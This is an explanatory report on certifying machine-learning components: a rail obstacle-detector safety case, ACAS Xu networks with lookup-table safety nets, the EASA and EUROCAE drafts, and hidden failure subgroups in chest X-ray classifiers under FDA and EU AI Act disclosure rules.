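TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports the assessor's verdict on the example safety case, which dealt mainly with the problems specific to machine learning. The assessment was an exercise within the project and no approval depended on it. The assessors were also partners of the people whose work they judged. According to Röhrig, they had to start late because missing test data had delayed the project and the final safety case was ready only towards the end.

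TÜV NORD found the approach suitable in principle, but the process had not reached the maturity that assessors are used to from conventional software. The partners would have to carry out the approach more completely and thoroughly in many places, above all in proving that their measures work as claimed. Approval would depend on this proof, because Röhrig reads the rail rules as requiring it in place of the missing standard.

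The detection system also fell short of the required 600 metres, and evidence about weak slices cannot make up for that. If the detection range is shorter than the train's stopping distance, a low miss rate within that range supports a safety claim only for a slower train.

The project had not examined whether its software tools were suitable. TÜV NORD considers this check more important than in conventional development, where programmers write the functions themselves. A network learns its functions from example data through a training program, and an error in that program is harder to discover in the finished product. The tools that look for weaknesses deserve the same scrutiny, although an error in them hides a problem from the assessor rather than changing the network.

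Finally, TÜV NORD observed that the outcome depended more on individual expert judgement than usual. Assessors mostly check a conventional system against rules, but here they had to engage with the particular application and its safety argument. This reliance on judgement makes the verdict harder to predict and repeat. The two reviewers who scored defeaters in the first section agreed only moderately at best, and there is no obvious reason why two rail assessors would do much better without agreed thresholds.

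### Evidence that an assessor could accept

These criticisms suggest that the developers would need to supplement a finding such as the weakness in inner-city areas. They could follow Fraunhofer's suggestion and exclude those areas from the ODD. This is easier to enforce on a railway than on a road, because a train cannot leave its track and the developers can list the excluded stretches in advance. It could also be expensive, since many regional trains end in city centres.

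To prove that the measure works, the developers would have to show that the location itself causes the weakness. If the detector fails because people are standing close together, it will also fail at a village station after a football match. Fraunhofer's matching method could help by comparing crowded city scenes with equally crowded scenes elsewhere.

The developers would also have to show that the detector is good enough on the rest of the line. The published totals make this doubtful. Even if half of the 4,995 people were in inner-city pictures and the detector had missed them all, it would have found only 34% of the others. Some of those people may have been too small or too far from the track to matter, but the developers would have to count them and say so.

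The assessor would then want to know how far to trust the labels behind the finding. Checking them would require a sample of hand-labelled railway pictures, including some showing people whom CLIP failed to label. The assessor would also need a measurement of how often the search detects planted weaknesses in railway pictures.

These results need to be compared with a limit, and the project had none. Human drivers' performance could provide one. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, point out that the EU regulation on risk assessment allows a simplified approval if the new system's functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces. Both work at a research centre attached to Germany's Federal Railway Authority. They argue that developers could hardly use this route for obstacle detection because so few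 measurements of drivers had been published. They therefore provide 711 measurements of drivers' reaction time and distance to the obstacle from controlled experiments.

The experiments varied the train's speed, the size of the obstacle and its colour contrast, among other things. Drivers presumably have weak slices too, so their results could supply a threshold for each slice. For example, if drivers notice a low-contrast obstacle only at 200 metres (an invented figure), developers could require the detector to find such obstacles at 200 metres or more, and set a longer distance for bright ones.

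The comparison has limits. Tagiew and Balaji note that a technical system takes over only some of the driver's mental tasks, so matching drivers at spotting obstacles does not make the train as safe as one with a driver. Drivers may also be more alert in an experiment than at the end of a night shift, which would make the threshold stricter than everyday practice. And a detector can fail where no driver would, for instance by missing one of two people standing side by side. Developers using a threshold based on drivers' reaction distances would not notice this unless they also counted complete misses.

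### A shared vocabulary and an abandoned standard

The project led to two published specifications. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 (March 2025) defines terms for artificial intelligence in rail. DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (May 2025) explains how to describe an ODD for a railway and use it during development. This second specification is based on the project's classification of operating conditions, such as weather, infrastructure and speed limits.

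A shared classification makes the search for weak slices easier to check. Fraunhofer wrote software that compares the conditions in an ODD with the labels in a data set and shows the gaps. If the ODD includes snow but no picture is labelled as snowy, the assessor can see the gap at once. Two developers who use the same terms can also compare their lists of weak slices.

Neither specification provides thresholds for a detector. Fraunhofer, the standards body DIN and the engineering association VDE drafted a plan for another document on how AI, safety and rail experts should work together to choose the measurements for a safety case. They dropped the plan because important partners lacked the resources and other topics took priority in the project.

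## Aircraft collision avoidance: fencing off the regions where a network fails

The railway project could not show that it had found every serious weakness in its person detector. Researchers have come much closer to showing this for a network that steers drones away from other aircraft. The network only has to copy a table of answers, so they can check where its answers are wrong and use the table there instead.

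ACAS Xu belongs to a new family of collision avoidance systems and is designed for unmanned aircraft. Every second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The choice depends on the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, the speeds of both, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Engineers computed lookup tables in advance that hold an estimated penalty for every advisory at each combination of values on a grid, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest penalty.

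These tables take up about 4 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the 512 MB of memory in a current flight management computer. Because of the tables' size, researchers at Stanford had proposed replacing them with small neural networks that approximate them.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. They consider this insufficient for a network that approximates the table, because the network's inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the tested points. Their program, also called Reluplex, proves statements about every input in a region, which is known as formal verification. They used it to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks.

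### A network with the table as its fallback

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) argue that those ten properties are not enough for certification. They want the system to agree with the tables everywhere and designed a hybrid controller to achieve this.

1. They train networks to reproduce the tables.
2. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points on the tables' grid.
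3. For each box, they work out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it, and compare these with the tables' advisories at the corners.
4. If they cannot prove that the two agree, they put the box and its table entries into a "safety net".
5. In flight, a check module looks up whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If it does, the controller uses the table entries, and otherwise it uses the network.

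For a box b, agreement means that

advisories of the network in b ⊆ advisories of the tables in b.

If every corner of the box has "strong left", the network has to give "strong left" throughout the box. If some corners have "strong left" and others "weak left", the network may give either one anywhere inside.

The program DeepPoly completes most of the proofs by calculating bounds on the network's outputs, which are scores for each advisory. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Suppose that in one box the score for "strong left" always lies between 10 and 14, and every other advisory scores at least 15. The network then always chooses "strong left". If the bounds for "strong right" were 13 and 20, the ranges would overlap, and DeepPoly could not prove which advisory the network chooses, because its bounds may be wider than the true ranges. Two slower but exact programs,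 Reluplex and Planet, then check the unresolved boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each network design, and the exact programs took 48 to 63 hours.

A box without a proof goes into the safety net even if the network would have been right there, so an inconclusive proof uses extra memory but doesn't make the controller less safe. Missing a weak slice during a search does make it less safe, because the network stays in use on that slice.

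### How much of the input space failed

With five inputs, the grid has nearly 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced these to 304,000 by fixing the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second (about 260 and 245 knots) and considering only aircraft that have already lost their vertical separation. At the speed of their fastest run, checking the full grid would have taken more than 600 years on the same computer.

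The networks agreed with the tables about 95% of the time, but this average is not very informative. A program that always answered "clear of conflict" would agree with the tables in 95% of cases when the other aircraft is more than 10,000 feet away, but in only 15% when it is closer than 5,000 feet. The networks' accuracy also drops at short range, where a wrong turn is most dangerous. Short-range encounters are therefore a weak slice, but the boxes locate the failures more precisely than a breakdown by distance could.

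Published figures for the size of the failure region differ. Each failed box takes 24 bytes to store. Damour and colleagues give about 4 kB for each of their two preferred designs, or about 170 boxes (0.06% of the total). Christensen and colleagues, summarising the same study, give 162 kB and 39 kB for its best designs, or up to 2.2% and 0.5% of the boxes. For the older Stanford networks, Damour and colleagues give 974 kB, which implies that about 13% of the boxes failed.

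The figures for memory differ even more. Christensen and colleagues put the study's networks at 122 to 218 MB, while Pagetti (2023), one of Damour's co-authors, says in the talk *CertifAI chair* that networks reduce the memory from 4 GB to 3 MB. The smaller figure is more plausible, because a network with five inputs, six layers of 50 nodes and five outputs has 13,305 parameters, so the 45 networks in Pagetti's outline would take 2.4 MB at 4 bytes per parameter. All of these network sizes would fit in the 512 MB computer, but an assessor would still want the discrepancies explained, particularly the one about failed boxes, because the list of failed boxes is the central piece of evidence.

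### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built their own safety nets for two simplified public systems. HCAS advises on turning, and VCAS advises on climbing and descending. The team ran the networks on every grid point and stored each point where the answer was wrong, rather than proving anything about boxes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
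| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points stored in the safety net (calculated) | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

A worse network needs a larger safety net, but the combined system still gives the right answer at every grid point. The developers therefore don't need an operational profile like the one the seabed robot's failure probability depended on. The network's output is never used at the stored points, however often an aircraft meets them.

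But the guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, the software rounds the actual situation to the nearest grid point. HCAS has grid values of 40 and 60 seconds for the time to the closest approach, so the software is off by 10 seconds when the true value is 50. The original system interpolates between table entries instead, so the two agree at every grid point but may give different advice between them. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the space between the points, but with a looser definition of agreement.

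The method also works only as long as the failure region stays small. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full version of the vertical system would have about 130 million grid points per network. If nine such networks still failed on 2.23% of the points, and each stored point still took 280 bytes, the safety net would need about 7 GB. Their proposed format, which uses 17 bytes per point, would reduce this to about 440 MB, which would barely fit in the flight computer.

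### What changes with camera images

In *DEEL certification workgroup*, Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation". A known failure region is strong evidence here because the network has few inputs, the tables supply a reference answer, the boxes cover the whole input space, and the switch to the table is simple. For networks that take camera images as input, each of these advantages is weaker or absent.

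Each box in the ACAS Xu proof is defined by ranges of three numbers. A picture from the underwater robot in an earlier section contains 196,608 numbers. Even if developers split the range of each number only into a dark half and a bright half, they would get 2^196,608 boxes, a number with more than 59,000 digits. The boxes would also not correspond to anything useful. Thousands of pixel values change when a half-hidden pedestrian takes one step, so no simple set of ranges describes half-hidden pedestrians.

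The tables also give the right advisory for any grid point without human help. For images, people have to supply the right answers one picture at a time, because nobody has a formula for deciding whether any possible image shows a pedestrian. Such a formula could replace the network. Formal verification of image networks therefore often aims to prove something weaker, such as that the output stays the same when the pixels of a labelled picture change slightly. Such a proof gives little assurance about a different pedestrian in a different street. Without the formula, the car also has no table to fall back on, so it would have to slow down or stop.

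The ACAS Xu boxes cover every situation within the stated ranges, whereas slices based on labels cover only the conditions that somebody thought of. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes an industrial image-based system whose developers specify an ODD for the system, derive one for the machine-learning component, and design the data set to comply with the component's ODD. This process can show that the data contain the listed conditions, but not that the network is right on every image taken under them.

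The ACAS Xu check module only compares a few numbers with stored limits, so engineers can verify it like any other software. A similar check for half-hidden pedestrians would be harder to verify because it would first have to detect them.

Some camera weaknesses do allow a simple switch. Suppose a network for detecting runways often fails when the sun is low and straight ahead. The aircraft can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, without using the camera, so the developers could reliably fence off this condition. They could still only estimate the failure rates inside and outside the fence from samples, and there might be other weak regions nobody had found.

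### Limits of the proof

Even for ACAS Xu, the proof assumes fixed speeds, so it doesn't fully establish that the controller is safe. Damour and colleagues justify these speeds by saying that they are the worst case "most of the time", and that decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. This gives a reason to expect similar results at lower speeds but doesn't prove them. It also doesn't cover faster aircraft, though the standards for these systems allow for ground speeds of up to 600 knots.

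The definition of agreement leaves another gap. In 87% of the boxes the tables have a single advisory, which the network must match. In the other 13%, or about 39,500 boxes, the network may give any advisory that appears at one of the corners. If a box has "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, a network that gave "strong right" next to the "strong left" corner would still pass. An assessor should ask how many boxes contain opposing advisories, and what happens to an aircraft that flies through one.

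Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can also make the network on board behave differently from the proven one. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, which presents a verification program, gives an example. In single precision, a computer can represent both 1 and 2⁻²⁴ exactly, but not their sum. If it adds 2⁻²⁴ to 1 and then subtracts 1, the result is 0. If it subtracts 1 from 1 first and then adds 2⁻²⁴, the result is 2⁻²⁴. A flight computer that adds up the network's terms in a different order from the verification program can therefore get slightly different costs. This matters when two advisories have almost the same cost, which Damour and colleagues observed at very short range.

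A verification program can allow for rounding by widening its bounds slightly. With the grid-point method, developers can instead repeat the check on the flight computer. Because the software moves every situation to a grid point, the check covers every input the network will ever receive. At the speeds that Christensen and colleagues measured on a desktop processor, checking all the points of both systems would take about half an hour. A computer 100 times slower would need about two days.

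A perfect copy of the tables also reproduces any mistakes in them. Damour and colleagues use the tables as the specification because they are part of a standard that the authorities have recognised. Their safety argument, which has about 120 elements, includes the defeater that using standardised data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity. They respond by simulating encounters with both the hybrid controller and the original tables and comparing the behaviour. This can reveal differences between the two designs, but both will reproduce any bad advice in the tables.

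Safe individual advisories also do not guarantee a safe flight, because each advisory changes the situation in which the system chooses the next one. *Reluplex* proves properties of the networks' individual outputs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examines the closed loop of network and aircraft and finds the compressed prototype unsafe. This finding applies to compression by networks alone, without a safety net, but it shows why developers of a hybrid controller also need evidence about whole encounters.

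### NASA's list of evidence

These gaps concern different stages of development, and NASA has published a list that helps to place them. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, concentrate on networks like those for ACAS Xu, which learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. They recommend at least the following evidence:

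- the requirements, including safety constraints and the intended operating environment
- the choice of algorithm, and the model's design, complexity and performance
- results showing that the model reaches the required performance during development, when training is complete, and after engineers have converted it into executable software
- the details of that conversion
- the integration of the software into its component and then into the aircraft
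- verification and validation of all of these, including how well the tests cover the requirements

The list of failed boxes supports the claim about the trained model's performance. It doesn't cover rounding on the flight computer, which falls under conversion, or whole encounters, which fall under integration. Fixing the speeds also leaves a gap in coverage. An assessor using NASA's list would therefore ask for more evidence even if every proof were correct.

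Agogino and colleagues also want evidence that the data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate. For ACAS Xu, completeness is easy to show because the developers train the networks on the whole table. But Agogino and colleagues do not discuss how much evidence is sufficient, or how the amount should depend on the danger of a failure.

### What EASA expects

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance extends the usual development process with steps for managing data, training a model and verifying what the model has learned. EASA (2026) summarised its current expectations in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. The table applies these expectations to the hybrid controller.

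| Subject | What EASA asks for | What the hybrid controller offers |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | The limits of the intended domain, and what the system should not be used for | A range for each input |
| Performance | Evidence for normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, linked to the safety assessment | Agreement with the tables, box by box or point by point |
| Generalisation | Verification that the model also performs well enough on inputs outside its training data | A complete check of the grid, or a proof for whole boxes |
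| Monitoring | A way to detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour in service | Nothing in the design itself, although software could check that inputs stay within their ranges |

The ODD is easy to state for ACAS Xu because the inputs are physical quantities, but it is harder to derive for a camera. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, find that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its network. For instance, an operating manual may permit landings in haze, but somebody still has to decide which images count as hazy and how many to include in the tests.

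Issue 02 calls for a measurable limit on the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a model performs on new inputs than on its training data. According to Christensen and colleagues, the guidance itself states that the usual statistical limits are too loose for large networks. They argue that a safety net solves this problem because it makes the gap exactly zero. The gap is zero at the grid points, but a certification authority would also have to accept how the software treats situations between them.

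The questions in EASA's conference paper suggest a procedure for handling a known weakness, though the paper does not prescribe one. For the runway detector that fails in low sun, the developers would first have to include the failures in the aircraft's safety assessment. They could then exclude low sun from the ODD, or add a second way of finding the runway and show that it works in those conditions. EASA also expects users to receive the information they need to understand a system's limitations, so the pilots would have to know about the restriction. After approval, the operator would watch for similar failures in other conditions.

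EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is insufficient on its own, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic. A low sun that blinds the camera may also dazzle the pilot, who could then be unable to take over when the detector fails.

EASA would apply a similar test to AI-based tools that developers use for safety work. A tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output. Developers who rely on unverified output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A slice search that uses a vision-language model to label pictures would probably need qualification if its empty result appeared in a safety argument. It would need less if people relabelled the pictures by hand.

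### Rules and standards still in draft

None of this was binding aviation law by the autumn of 2026. EASA published its first rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The public could comment until March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September.

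A second proposal is meant to apply these general specifications to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, and in September AVweb still described it as a future step.

ACAS Xu may fall outside the first proposal. A drone that turns away from a collision by itself, with no time for anyone to intervene, would probably belong to EASA's Level 3, advanced automation. EASA first covered this level in Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August. The draft also splits the generalisation requirement into a part that developers address before testing the model and a part they address afterwards. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net satisfies the second part, but concede that the statistical limits needed for the first are still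 too loose for large networks.

Manufacturers are also waiting for a technical standard for developing and verifying such systems. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have worked on it together since 2019. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE International as ARP6983. Damour and colleagues based their development process on the joint working group's early work. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the accompanying document on use cases is due in June 2027.

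## Chest X-ray classifiers: hidden subgroups and what regulators ask to be disclosed

EASA expects pilots to know the limits of the systems they rely on. Medical imaging relies on the same idea, since a doctor usually reviews a network's output before it affects a patient's care. Manufacturers describe how well a device works and for whom, and clinicians are supposed to allow for its weaknesses. But manufacturers can disclose only the weaknesses they know about, and medical data often lack the labels needed to find them.

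A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different. If the test data have only the broad label, the common kinds dominate the average, and nobody notices that the network fails on a rare one. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the hidden failures may be the most harmful.

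### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

The paper's most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can kill if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. A patient who already has one is in much less danger, and the tube shows up clearly on an X-ray.

The researchers examined a network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then labelled the test images for drains so that the team could score the network separately on collapsed lungs with and without them.

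They used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases had a drain, so the average mostly reflected how well the network did on treated patients. The overall score of 0.87 closely matched the published result for this type of network, so it gave no reason for suspicion. The network seems to have learned partly to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

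The three figures are not quite consistent. If the network had to separate both groups from the same X-rays of other patients, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91. The published figure is lower, which suggests that the comparisons used different X-rays or different labels. A safety argument would also need the miss rate at the threshold a hospital uses, which an AUC doesn't provide. But the gap between the groups is large, and the network does worse on the group in which a missed case is more dangerous.

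This matters even more in an emergency department that wants to find new collapsed lungs, because it will use the network almost entirely on people without drains, who made up only a fifth of the test cases.

### Three ways to bring a subgroup to light

The radiologist found the drains by looking through the network's mistakes for a pattern, a method Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call error auditing. It takes less labelling than the alternatives, but the auditor has to recognise the pattern and may miss one that occurs in only a few cases.

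In schema completion, experts instead list the subgroups in advance and label the test data accordingly. The researchers did this for a network that finds hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The network had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but it found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 that the radiologist labelled as subtle. It therefore missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical. The subtle group is so small that its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 96%.

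Neither method requires relabelling the much larger training set. But schema completion finds only the subgroups that someone thought to list, and a new treatment can make that list out of date.

The third approach is to group the images with software. The researchers clustered the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so an analyst who looked at both would probably have noticed the drains.

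The same method failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The network's AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, but the disease was about as common in the cluster with many errors (12%) as in the one with few (8%). Part of the problem was that the original labels marked only 60% of the cases of this disease as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this weakness is unlikely to matter to patients, since the disease is rarely urgent.

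### Newer studies and the missing labels

Later work describes the same problem in other kinds of imaging. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, warns that a model can look excellent at deciding whether a slide contains cancer and still fail on rare or aggressive variants, or misread tissue altered by treatment. The review says such failures often show up only when someone breaks down the results, for instance by tumour grade, treatment status or scanner.

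A subgroup breakdown has to use the right attribute to reveal a weakness. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined networks that detect abnormalities in small regions of mammograms. The networks were more likely to miss architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Race and density were not significantly associated with misses, although density did affect false alarms. If a manufacturer had reported misses only by race and density, the results could have looked reassuring despite this weakness.

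*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the metadata that developers have. The network may rely on a mark left by one hospital's equipment, or on a sign of treatment the patient has received, such as a chest drain. Training methods that protect a network's worst-performing group usually need the groups to be defined in advance, so they do not help with a subgroup that nobody has identified.

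Some of the causes may be invisible to a radiologist. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* examines properties of the image signal that are not found in clinical records. Breaking results down by age or sex cannot isolate these properties. Monitors for unfamiliar images catch obvious outliers but are poor at detecting small differences in how a machine took the image.

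### What the FDA asks manufacturers to report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews companies' applications to sell medical devices. On 7 January 2025 it issued a draft of its recommendations for devices that use AI, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Under the draft, the labelling that comes with a device should include:

- the source and size of the validation data, and the performance criteria that the manufacturer set in advance
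- the device's performance, with a confidence interval for every estimate
- its performance in important subgroups, generally by patient characteristics (such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity), by geographic site and by the equipment that collected the data
- the subgroup results at each operating point, where users can choose between several
- all known limitations, including those too mild to need a formal warning

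The operating point is the threshold above which the device reports a finding. A lower threshold would catch more untreated collapsed lungs but cause more false alarms, so a hospital that can change the threshold needs the subgroup results at each available threshold.

The list of patient characteristics contains only examples, and chest drains are not among them. A manufacturer that knew about the drains should still report the weakness as a known limitation, but one that had never labelled drains could follow every recommendation without disclosing the weakness.

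The draft is also not binding. It uses "should" for FDA recommendations, and manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. The binding rule on labelling is more general and requires that the directions for a prescription device let a licensed practitioner use it safely for its intended purpose.

The document was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency had just made finishing it a top priority for the next twelve months. An earlier FDA list had put it in the second tier.

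Guidance on planned changes is further along, as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the updates it covers without a new application for each. The FDA guidance also describes which changes still need a new application.

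Such a plan could suit a subgroup on which the network is known to perform poorly, but it cannot set a performance limit for a subgroup that nobody has found. For example, the manufacturer might propose to collect X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs, retrain the network, and release the new version only if it meets separate limits for patients with and without drains.

The FDA is at an earlier stage with generative AI, such as software that drafts a radiologist's report. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that raises the possibility of a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors. The paper sets no regulatory expectations, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

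### Reading a public summary

The FDA usually publishes a summary of the evidence for a device it has cleared. Here is an invented example for a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, with the subgroup results and intervals that the draft recommends.

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Number | Found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 276 | 92% | 88–95% |
| Women | 140 | 129 | 92% | 86–96% |
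| Men | 160 | 147 | 92% | 87–95% |
| Hospital A | 180 | 166 | 92% | 87–95% |
| Hospital B | 120 | 110 | 92% | 85–95% |

We can infer from the table that the classifier found about nine in ten collapsed lungs in these two hospitals. A very large difference between the rates for men and women is unlikely, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a gap of several percentage points.

Now suppose somebody labels the drains in the same 300 X-rays and learns that the classifier found 233 of the 240 treated patients (97%) but only 43 of the 60 untreated ones (72%). Every figure in the published table is still correct. The figures looked so even because both sexes and both hospitals had a similar share of treated patients.

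The summary therefore can't be used to predict the detection rate at a hospital with a different mix of treated and untreated patients. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the rate would be about 72%, well below the lowest interval in the table. The test included only 60 untreated patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 81%. Before relying on the headline figure, a hospital would have to ask how many of the test patients had already been treated.

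These summaries are most useful when they describe the test patients in enough detail for a buyer to compare them with its own patients. In this case, though, a longer table of age groups and scanner models would not have helped.

### The EU's duties and their new date

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this disclosure for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it.

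Neither article sets a numerical threshold, so an assessor would face the same problem as in the rail project. The duty to report on groups also applies only "where appropriate". If a provider knew about the drains, the duty to state circumstances that affect accuracy would seem to cover them anyway. If it did not know, that duty would apply only if the weakness was foreseeable, and the provider and the regulator could easily disagree about that.

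The great majority of AI-based medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software, will fall under these rules because they need a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that needing this check makes a device high-risk under the AI Act.

The duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed this date to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

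Industry associations wanted device law alone to cover these products. The EU's legislators refused, but they allowed the European Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details. Until then, manufacturers cannot be sure Articles 13 and 15 will apply to them in full.

A separate proposal to reform device law, described in AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, would move some software for non-serious conditions into a class that needs no notified body, and so out of the high-risk category. A classifier for collapsed lungs would probably remain high-risk, because the condition can be life-threatening. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee supports removing AI requirements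 that duplicate device law, though the committee's position is not law.

To compare ethnic groups, a manufacturer has to process sensitive personal data. The AI Act permits this in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The amendment makes subgroup testing easier by bringing this permission forward, so that providers can use it while they prepare for their other duties.

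### Can the clinician recognise the weak slice?

A warning reduces risk if the clinician can tell that it applies to the patient and has a better way to reach a diagnosis. Chest drains easily meet the first condition, because the tube is visible on the X-ray and the clinician usually knows about it anyway. A warning that the classifier is unreliable for patients without a drain would therefore be easy to follow.

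It would also remove most of the reason for having the classifier, because doctors usually already know that a patient with a chest drain has had a collapsed lung. The manufacturer could narrow the intended use to patients under treatment, perhaps to check whether the lung has expanded again, but a high AUC for detecting the condition doesn't show that the network can follow its progress. An accurate restriction may make the device unsellable, which gives the manufacturer a reason to repair the network instead.

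The hip fractures are harder to handle with a warning. If the manufacturer warns that the network is more likely to miss subtle fractures, the warning applies to every X-ray on which the network finds nothing, because a clinician has to find a fracture before knowing it is subtle. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a fracture and the network misses 2, the clinician has to recheck about 900 negative X-rays to find them. That may be worth doing, but it is the same work as before, and the manufacturer has only shifted responsibility for the subtle fractures to the clinician. Excluding subtle fractures from the intended use would fail for the same reason, just as a car cannot exclude pedestrians it has not detected.

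The mammography networks have one weakness of each kind. A radiologist can see that a breast is dense and treat a reported abnormality with more caution. But the network also tends to miss architectural distortions, and the radiologist can't tell that this weakness applies to an image without first spotting the distortion. If a weakness is caused by something in the image signal, the radiologist may be unable to recognise the cause, and only software that checks the image or the machine's settings could apply the restriction.

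The FDA draft gives an example of a limitation that is useful to disclose. The training data may have contained only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, and users benefit from knowing this when the device suggests that diagnosis. The clinician can see from the device's output when this warning applies. When the device misses a disease, the clinician has no such cue, because the output looks the same as for a healthy patient.

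The timing of the warning matters too. Some software sorts the queue so that radiologists read X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung first. If the software misses a patient whose collapsed lung is untreated, the harm comes from the wait. A warning to the radiologist doesn't shorten that wait, even if it leads to a more careful reading.

### Evidence that a warning works

A manufacturer that relies on clinicians to compensate for a weakness needs evidence that they will. In its draft, the FDA allows manufacturers to control risks through the screen and the labelling, but asks them to keep the analysis of whether this works separate from the description of the screen.

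A calculation shows what the analysis would have to establish. Take 100 untreated collapsed lungs, and suppose that a radiologist working alone would miss 10. The invented classifier finds 72 and misses 28. If the radiologist confirms all 72, the number missed by the pair depends on how many of the other 28 the radiologist overlooks:

| Share of the 28 that the radiologist overlooks | Missed by the pair |
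|---|---|
| 25% | 7 |
| 36% | 10 |
| 50% | 14 |

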